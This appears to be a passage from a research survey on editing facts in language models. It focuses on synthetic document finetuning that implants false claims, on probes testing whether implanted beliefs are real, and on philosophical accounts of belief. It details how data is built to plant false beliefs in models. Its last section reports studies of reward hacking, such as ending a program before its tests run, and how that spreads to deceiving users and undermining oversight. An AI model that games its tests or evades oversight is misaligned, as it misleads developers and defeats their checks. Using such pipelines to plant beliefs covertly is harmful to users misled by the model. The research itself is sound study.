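| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Simple retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Retrieval in several rounds | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
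| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

After ROME or MEMIT edits, the model did worse on the new facts than with no update. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate copy of one weight matrix, changed almost nothing. With LoRA, the model learned many individual facts, but it lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on facts from before 2024 and could rarely combine several dates.

Retrieval, which puts looked-up facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, worked much better for recent facts but badly for older ones. Its store held only facts from 2024 onwards, so a question about 2014 brought up facts from the wrong period, and these seem to have overridden what the model already knew.

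Chronos, which Liu and colleagues developed, takes dates into account when searching and arranges the results on a timeline. It also prompts the model to add relevant events from before 2024 from its own memory. Without this last step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The benchmark favours retrieval in one respect, because the store contains the same dated facts that the researchers used to write the questions about recent events.

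Retrieval had a large advantage in Ren and colleagues' experiments, even though each fact changed only once. After sequential edits to the DeepSeek reasoning model, the retrieval method SCR gave the new answer to 90% of the original questions and 90% of the reworded ones, compared with 46% and 35% for AlphaEdit. On questions that required using the new fact, SCR scored 45% and AlphaEdit 8%.

An edit is less useful if it works only when a question is worded in a familiar way. GRACE stores edits outside the original weights and retrieves them when a prompt is similar enough. With GRACE, the model gave the new answer to 38% of the original questions but only 3% of the reworded ones.

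Adding text to a store is faster than editing a model's weights, but searching the store and processing the longer prompt slow down the model's answers. Editing the weights does not slow them down.

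## Implanting facts with many synthetic documents

O'Neill and colleagues got better results from 24 varied examples of a fact than from one repeated statement. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses much more variety, training a model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat one claim as true. Because the documents resemble pretraining text, the model might learn the claim the same way it learned other facts.

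In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on synthetic documents could implant all but the most implausible claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) then tested how deep such beliefs go. Both groups mostly implanted false claims, which the model would not otherwise assert, so the effect is easy to see.

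### From a claim to a training set

Suppose the claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The first step is to write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. Writing this out settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

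A language model then condenses the description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, turns each type into more specific ideas, and writes several documents per idea. Finally, it criticizes and revises each document.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts greatly strengthened the resulting belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues later confirmed that consistency matters. Starting from poor documents, they got large improvements by making the text agree with the description and support the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

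For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, 20 million tokens in total, for about $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic one, leaving the marker out of the loss. Both steps are meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then finetuned the model with LoRA to predict this text, as in pretraining.

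### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 claims in four classes, defined by how strongly the claims conflict with what a model already knows. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
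| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in August 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

(One claim in the last class, that attackers killed or injured Minnesota state lawmakers in June 2025, describes something that really happened, so the list seems to contain a slip.)

The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B with three methods: SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers used the most convincing one. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and ambiguous answers didn't count.

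The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links one short subject to one short object. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences and rewrite them in that form. The model couldn't connect a sentence with the others if it left out the context, but including the context made the activations that the edit relies on noisier. Adding more rewrites of each sentence didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results here are therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the short facts it was designed for.

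### Using an implanted claim

A model that believes a claim should use it even when nobody asks about it. Slocum and colleagues gave practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, to the models implanted with the cake claim. They also asked about direct consequences, such as heat safety rules in commercial bakeries, and requested rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the claim. One was how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

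With both SDF and prompting, the models usually answered in line with the false claim, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the SDF model built its solution around these prices and cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered the effect. However, the task hinted at the claim by mentioning that traders seem to cluster their orders at certain percentage levels.

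SDF models also gave the false answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as often as in English, although all the documents were in English. But in Gaber and colleagues' experiments, exposures in one language had almost no effect in another. The difference may be because Llama 3.3 70B is ten times as large as their largest model and knew these languages before it saw any of the claims.

### Holding a claim under challenge

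Prompting and SDF gave very different results once Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told the models that their latest finetuning had contained something false and asked them to answer from common sense. The SDF models gave the false answer only slightly less often than before, while the prompted models often switched to the true one. When asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, but the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it.

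In another test, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. The SDF models usually maintained the claim and often defended it with details from the invented world. When asked to criticize a text that contained the claim, they typically missed the error unless the claim was one of the least plausible.

To test whether SDF only teaches a model to pretend that a claim is true, the researchers instructed an ordinary model to do so. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when told to scrutinize its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned subtle claims and claims about past events much more readily than the SDF models did.

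Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, looking for contradictions. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. With the cake claim, it sometimes recalled that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. But 1,200 tokens is short for a reasoning model, and the researchers suggest that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they believe. A model trained to do so might behave differently.

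Documents in the prompt reduced belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full description of the true facts. But for most types of claim, a search result describing the false world misled the original model about as strongly. The SDF models may therefore have been following an authoritative source, as models often do with retrieved text, rather than recovering the facts they had originally learned.

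### What probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also examined how models represent the claims internally. From the activations $a$ that a statement produces, a linear probe estimates the probability that it is true as

$$\sigma(w^{\top}a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. A standard probe learns these numbers from statements that have nothing to do with the implanted claims. The researchers used 200 true and false statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as company or plant. They then applied the probe to both versions of each claim, and counted a success only if it classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

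SDF did well on this standard probe, except with the most egregious claims. Prompting also did well, even though the prompted models had often abandoned their claims under pressure. Passing the probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief, since it may only reflect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation.

An adversarial probe is a harder test because it is also trained on implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted claims about. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, labelled by what is true, and tested it on the remaining one. If a single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths, this procedure should find it. The probe detected most of the false claims, but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five events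 before it.

The implanted true claims keep the probe from succeeding by recognizing synthetic training text. When the researchers left these claims out, the probe detected more of the events before the cutoff.

Even then, a probe that classifies a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may rely on any difference that accompanies falsehood in its training examples. To find out what it relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke down the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of more interpretable features. Some of the features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, which suggests disbelief, but one responded to hypothetical scenarios and others separated normal things from unusual ones.

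The synthetic documents contained words of surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have picked out claims that the model had learned from text expressing surprise. That would not necessarily mean the model disbelieved them, since people can remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it. A linear probe can also miss a distinction that the model represents in a more complicated way, so failing to find a difference does not prove that the model believes the claims.

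### Why egregious claims stay brittle

When an implanted claim is egregiously false, a model's answer depends heavily on the form of the question. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both this law and the real inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

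The likely reason is that the documents add a claim without removing what contradicts it. Much of what a model knows, from planetary orbits to textbook formulas, depends on the inverse square law, and documents about one claim leave most of this in place. An ordinary physics problem doesn't require the model to decide which law is right, so the recent training can determine the answer. Asking the model to compare the two laws directly brings in the older knowledge. Much less in a model's training data depends on how Kansas voted in 2022. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but it fits the argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a belief's stability across contexts depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it.

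Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would succeed. Before training, they measured the log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in most of their belief scores. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

Churina and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, since the most familiar facts were the easiest to replace in their models. But they mainly asked direct questions, and SDF can often make a model answer those with egregious falsehoods. The weakness appears when a model has to criticize the implanted claim or compare it with the truth.

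### How much repetition a belief needs

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The models typically began to favour the false version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, most answers to direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff matched the false version. Scores for egregious claims, and for the test that shows the model both versions, kept rising with more documents.

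These numbers are far higher than the few hundred exposures after which Gaber and colleagues' models had learned most of the invented facts. An implanted claim usually has to displace an answer the model already gives, and the documents also have to cover several key facts. The small number of updates may be another reason, since 500 documents at eight per step provide only about 60 steps.

To separate the effects of repetition and variety, the researchers kept the number of steps fixed and used fewer distinct documents, so that the model saw each one more often. This did not weaken belief in the more plausible claims, but it did weaken belief in egregious ones. For example, when the claim was that most code reviewers skip any section marked "ignore below", 80% of the model's answers about it were false after one pass over 40,000 documents, but only 50% were false after 20 passes over 2,000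 documents.

The kind of variety also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 texts but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, a single prompt produced only paraphrases of the original description. The number of prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions, but using more prompts greatly improved performance on questions involving consequences and estimates.

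The apparent reliability of the documents made little difference. Beliefs were equally strong whether the claims were attributed to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Models can learn to favour certain sources when their training data conflict, but in this experiment no synthetic document contradicted the claim.

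The researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the model could tell from the notice that the documents were false, so it either didn't use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

Training on conversations in which the instructions told the model to pretend did keep it from believing the false claims. Without those instructions, the model stopped giving the false answers. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

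Belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### One model for any claim

SDF requires new documents and a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that believes any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, each training example has a tag containing a claim, followed by a document that treats the claim as true, and the loss covers only the document. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3 8B, on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. They included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

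Models can usually use a fact in the prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model would treat the claim as its own knowledge. They used claims the model had not seen in training. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. An appendix gives lower rates for what seems to be the same measure, about 0.54 with 100 claims and 0.76 with 4,000, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact rates.

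The number of documents per claim mattered less. With 40 training claims, the belief rate was 0.21 for one document per claim and 0.32 for 500. This makes sense because the model never trains on documents about the test claims. It probably learns a general habit of continuing as if the tagged claim were true, and it learns this habit more reliably from many different claims.

The habit is less reliable outside the training conditions. For false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A 27-billion-weight version acted on about 90% of the claims, but its belief rate never exceeded 0.2 because it usually mentioned the prompt as its source.

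Belief in tagged claims also weakened sooner under challenge. Except on claims about events after the cutoff, the prompt-conditioned model nearly matched models trained on each claim separately when questions asked about consequences or estimates. The separately trained models did better when a question assumed the truth or the user objected. In one test with 80 claims, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the claim after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

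### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without naming the tag or the prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose, and the model now maintained the claim after two objections in 55% of conversations.

But this reward matches the definition of the belief rate almost exactly. Before this stage, nothing had penalized the model for mentioning the prompt, so not mentioning it was some evidence that the model treated the claim as its own knowledge. Afterwards, a model that still treats the claim as an instruction can score equally well by not saying where the claim came from. In one discarded run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 but wrote almost no reasoning, which is where it might have mentioned the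 prompt. Testing on different kinds of question, as Sutradhar and Roger did, doesn't fully solve this problem because the scoring still depends on the same behaviour.

They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it would make more likely. It calculates a score for every token as

$$U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and $J_l$ is a matrix that estimates how changes in this state affect the final one. The function $\text{norm}$ is the model's last normalization step, and $U$ turns a final state into token scores. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" and "wrong" or their Chinese equivalents. The table shows the average count per layer just after the model has read the tag.

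| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Another false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model shows almost no sign of registering a tagged claim as false. These readings are a useful independent check because the reward didn't depend on them. But training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The prompt-conditioned model's readings also didn't predict which claims would survive two objections (a rank correlation of 0.03), though the readings after reinforcement learning did to some extent (−0.37). A low count is consistent with belief,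 but it could also mean that the model has become worse at flagging falsehoods of any kind.

### Side effects

Training on thousands of documents about one claim can make a model bring up the topic far too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this story might mention the drug when asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. Adding web text to the training data reduces the problem, and the marker at the start of each synthetic document reduces it further. Training links the topic to the marker, so the model is less likely to raise it elsewhere. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

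Training on false claims can also weaken a model's general distinction between true and false statements. On Llama 3 8B, a probe gave simple true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After SDF with one of three egregious claims, the gap shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical solutions reduced it to 0.75, so the change in subject matter may explain part of the effect.

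Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could still tell real things from fictional ones. They asked, for example, whether the mineral olivine is real or fictional, and did the same for "orrenite", which they had invented. For each entity $e$, they calculated

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

from the probabilities of the next word. The table shows the average for real entities minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none.

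| Model | Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | Newly invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 |

The drop came entirely from accepting fictional things as real. After ordinary SDF, the average probability assigned to an invented entity being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while confidence in the matching real entities didn't fall. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the damage wouldn't have been noticed from those scores alone. The documents describe nonexistent things in a confident, factual tone, which may make a model trained on them more likely to accept any unfamiliar name that sounds plausible.

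## Storing information and believing it

Training can leave a claim in a model's weights without making the model believe it. O'Neill and colleagues' model kept most of its gain in log-probability on some facts after it began failing every question about them. At the other extreme, SDF can make a model defend a false claim through several rounds of argument. In both cases the weights store something about the claim, but whether the model believes it depends on how belief is defined, and philosophers define it in quite different ways.

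### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a believer is any system whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent. The observer doesn't have to find the beliefs inside the system. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Observers can also make predictions from a system's physical make-up, or by assuming that it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring.

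On this view, a single answer is weak evidence of belief. Dennett describes a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to ask whether rabbits were birds, to settle a bet. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Dennett thinks we would need a lot of explanation before accepting that the man really believed rabbits were birds, presumably because so much else that an adult knows conflicts with it.

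One of Dennett's rules for deciding which beliefs a system has is to credit it with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. Exposure is normally enough, so few people would accept "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who had watched the loading. This rule constantly fails for language models, because they usually cannot answer a question about a fact that appeared only once in training. An observer can correct for this by considering how often and in how many wordings the fact appeared. But the observer is then relying heavily on an understanding of how training works, and less on treating the model as a rational agent.

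On dispositional accounts, believing something means having most of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will say so when asked, go to the fridge when making tea, and be surprised to find no milk there. The list of such dispositions is open-ended, and no single one is essential.

These accounts therefore allow in-between cases. Suppose someone can't recall a former teacher's name but picks it out of a list at once. This person has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Once you have described which ones, there is no further fact about whether the person believes that this was the teacher's name.

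### Information that stays isolated

A state can carry information and influence beliefs without being a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, so their minds probably store something about the rules, but most can't state those rules. In another example, each eye sees the same pattern of random dots, except that one patch is shifted sideways in one copy. People see the patch at a different depth from the other dots. Their visual system must register the shift, but they can't say why the patch looks closer or farther away.

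Stich calls these states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, and says they lack two features of beliefs. People normally have access to their beliefs, in that they can report them and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, since almost any belief can help produce almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs.

If we leave consciousness aside, a trace of a fact that shows up only in log-probabilities looks subdoxastic, or below the level of belief. It makes some words more probable, but the model cannot report the fact or combine it with others.

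A belief can also be accessible without being integrated with other beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion with the same title as Stich's, describes someone who is ready to judge that a certain rule of grammar holds and who believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken. Yet this person isn't disposed to draw the conclusion. A model is in a similar position when, after a direct edit, it gives Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location but can't give the country.

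### Whether models have beliefs at all

A more sceptical view is that language models have no beliefs because they only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, attribute this argument to Murray Shanahan and Emily Bender, among others. They reply that it confuses the goal of training with how a model achieves that goal. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking truth could also help a model predict text, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis proposes. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none.

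Whose beliefs they would be is also unclear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the idea that a model trained on many authors simulates whichever kind of writer fits the current text. Beliefs would then belong only to the simulated writers, and an edit might change one writer's beliefs but not the others'. A model could instead be more like a database, with no aim of its own to be consistent. Finetuning for truthful answers pushes a model towards a single set of views, but nobody knows how far. So when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be at fault, or the model may never have had a consistent set of beliefs to edit.

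### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because they consider its behaviour poor evidence of what it believes. People show what they think is likely by the bets they make, but a model can't receive a payout. Researchers can, however, inspect and change everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model internally marks claims as true or false, and whether those marks help determine what it writes. They propose four standards for judging whether a representation counts as a belief, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

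Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right where the model should know the answer, but accuracy alone isn't enough. Probes from an earlier study classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy, but this fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in sentences without a "not".

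Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If a claim is marked true, its negation should be marked false, and rewording the claim should not change its mark. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because other properties are about as coherent as truth. For example, a probe might have found what most Westerners believe rather than what is true.

Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard for practical reasons, since researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. There is some evidence that models don't always meet it. One study found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

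The use requirement is that a model's internal marks of truth or falsehood affect its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers could shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the belief.

The accuracy standard applies to the representation as a whole, so an implanted falsehood does not automatically fail it. A model that marks most claims correctly can still mark a false one as true, and Slocum and colleagues' standard probes rely on this.

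### Knowledge

Knowledge usually requires more than belief, and whether a model has it depends heavily on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a true belief to be consistent with everything else the believer accepts. It does know this if the belief only has to lead to correct predictions most of the time. It also knows this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. The first definition seems too strict, since plenty of people would say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a rule with exceptions.

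Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Philosophers most favored the definition that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which means arriving at a belief by aiming at the truth. 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. Only 11% of philosophers said that current models know things, while 54% said they don't. Computer scientists were split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought that a language model could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey dates from 2024, so opinions about current models may have changed. The virtue definition is also hard to apply, because there is no established test of whether a model is aiming at the truth.

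### What one new claim should change

Direct editing assumes that a model given one new fact should adjust the rest of its beliefs to fit. Philosophers call this belief revision, and Hase and colleagues argue that editing faces the same unsolved problems. Suppose a researcher edits a model to add the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, so the researcher can't say what the model should then answer about Obama's nationality.

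An edit that puts the Space Needle in London also lacks context. It includes no source or evidence, and it doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower or it always stood there. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven you have seen is black, and you then see a green apple. If the apple was the last thing in the world you hadn't seen, it proves that all ravens are black, but if billions of other things remain unseen, it is almost no evidence.

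To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues built a simplified world from Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of text about this world, until it could recall more than 90% of its 100,000 facts. They also gave the same data to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which assigns a probability to every claim and updates it by the rules of probability. For a person $s$, the probability of occupation $o_d$ is

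$$p(o_d \mid s)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d \mid o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s)$$

where $o_u$ runs over the possible places of education. The reasoner gets each probability by counting how often the corresponding statements appear, starting from a count of one for every option. An edit counts as 1,000 further statements, or as just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable.

Suppose the data make it 90% likely that someone went to an architecture school and 10% likely that they went to a law school, and that 80% of the architecture graduates and 5% of the law graduates are architects. The probability that this person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 73%. If an edit makes the law school 95% likely, that probability should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%.

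After LoRA edits, the real model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But when the ideal reasoner also changed its answer about a dependent fact, the model matched that new answer only 1% of the time. The average difference between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones for these facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, the model learned a person's new place of education but didn't change the person's occupation to match, from Hollywood producer to politician.

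The 1% result is not as bad as it looks. The ideal reasoner's formula ignores direct statements in the text about this person's occupation. Ignoring them is correct in the test world, where a program draws the occupation in each sentence at random from people with the same education. In the real world, someone who had often read that a person was an architect would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that the person had studied law. The result therefore depends on whether the model had inferred how this unusual world works, which is the point Hase and colleagues make about background beliefs. The model was also small, and it failed simple tests of logic even before the edits.

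### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model can often judge whether a fact is true without being able to produce it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on 150 invented facts, presented only as statements. They then tested whether the models could give each answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a wrong one. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while the ability to judge proposed answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

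They found the same gap in larger models on real facts that get little coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but when a score was proposed, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model will accept only the right score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and both scores in about 10%, assuming the two judgements are independent. A weak trace may be enough to recognise the right score when it is proposed, but not to pick it out from all possible scores.

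On a dispositional account, this is a typical in-between case. Stich's account is harder to apply, because the question may create the belief. Stich discusses an experiment in which men found a woman more attractive in a photo where her pupils had been enlarged, without noticing the pupils. Some might have noticed if asked about them, but Stich thinks they would then have been forming a new belief rather than reporting one they already had. A model that outputs "yes" when given a proposed answer may likewise be forming a judgement from information it couldn't otherwise report.

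Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer in each training statement with a new one. When asked to produce an answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the old and the new. The new training text didn't state that the old answer was false. Accepting both isn't always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures. The chart of popular songs is a clearer case, because normally only one song holds each position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. Even there, the models may have confused the dates without believing two incompatible things.

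### Whether confident answers last

If beliefs support one another, a fact should be harder to dislodge when the model also knows the facts around it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested this with 2,000 questions, each accompanied by about eight questions on related facts. They scored each fact by

$$S=\hat p(q^*)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(q_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

where $\hat p(q^*)$ is the share of repeated attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $\hat p(q_i)$ is the same share for each of the $m$ related questions. Weak spots count heavily. If a model always answers the main question correctly but answers four related ones correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, the score is 0.56, although the ordinary average of the four is 0.675.

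Giving the same answer every time was poor evidence that a model would keep that answer when the prompt changed. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added interfering text to the prompt, such as messages from several other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

Related knowledge did predict which answers the models would keep. The main comparison used a single piece of interfering text and covered only facts that the models had answered correctly every time. In three models, pressure from simulated peers lowered accuracy by 16% to 19% for the facts with the highest scores and by 26% to 29% for those with the lowest. In a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the drops were 11% and 23%, respectively.

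It is less clear that the related knowledge caused the difference. Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts it had got wrong. After training on rewordings of each fact, the model answered 30.9% of the questions correctly under interference. Training on questions based on supporting evidence raised this only to 33.4%. A third method trained the model to give the same answer whether the text around the question was related, irrelevant or missing, which raised accuracy to 60.6%. Training the model to ignore the surrounding text therefore helped much more than supporting information did.

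Resistance to pressure is also an imperfect sign of belief. A reasonable person may change their mind when several others disagree, or go along with a group they privately think is wrong. Xu and colleagues haven't checked their score against human judgements of what counts as real understanding.

### Whether a belief shapes later learning

A belief also affects what people learn from new experience. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a claim about reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training without doing the task. For example, a model might end a program before the tests of its code can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can also begin to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. Telling the model in its training prompts that such cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior.

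Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial debate. It also approved more of its own examples of reward hacking.

They then gave the model coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing them, until it cheated almost every time. The implanted claim offered no protection. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, the SDF models ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models with neither SDF nor a protective prompt. Models given the prompt but not SDF scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

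SDF did affect later learning when it added a connection the model didn't already have. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made this model give that kind of moral reasoning far more often, but had little such effect on the original model. They conclude that SDF can add associations but does not easily override strong existing ones, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour.

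This suggests that the implanted belief was shallow, but there are other explanations. The documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment by mentioning them together so often. The protective prompt may also work for reasons largely unrelated to belief. If the prompt appears only during training, the model can learn to associate cheating with it and behave normally when it is absent. A belief in the weights is always present, so it can't work that way. The study also covered only one model and one set of coding problems, and the implanted claim was more about what is acceptable than what is true.

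### Four cases compared

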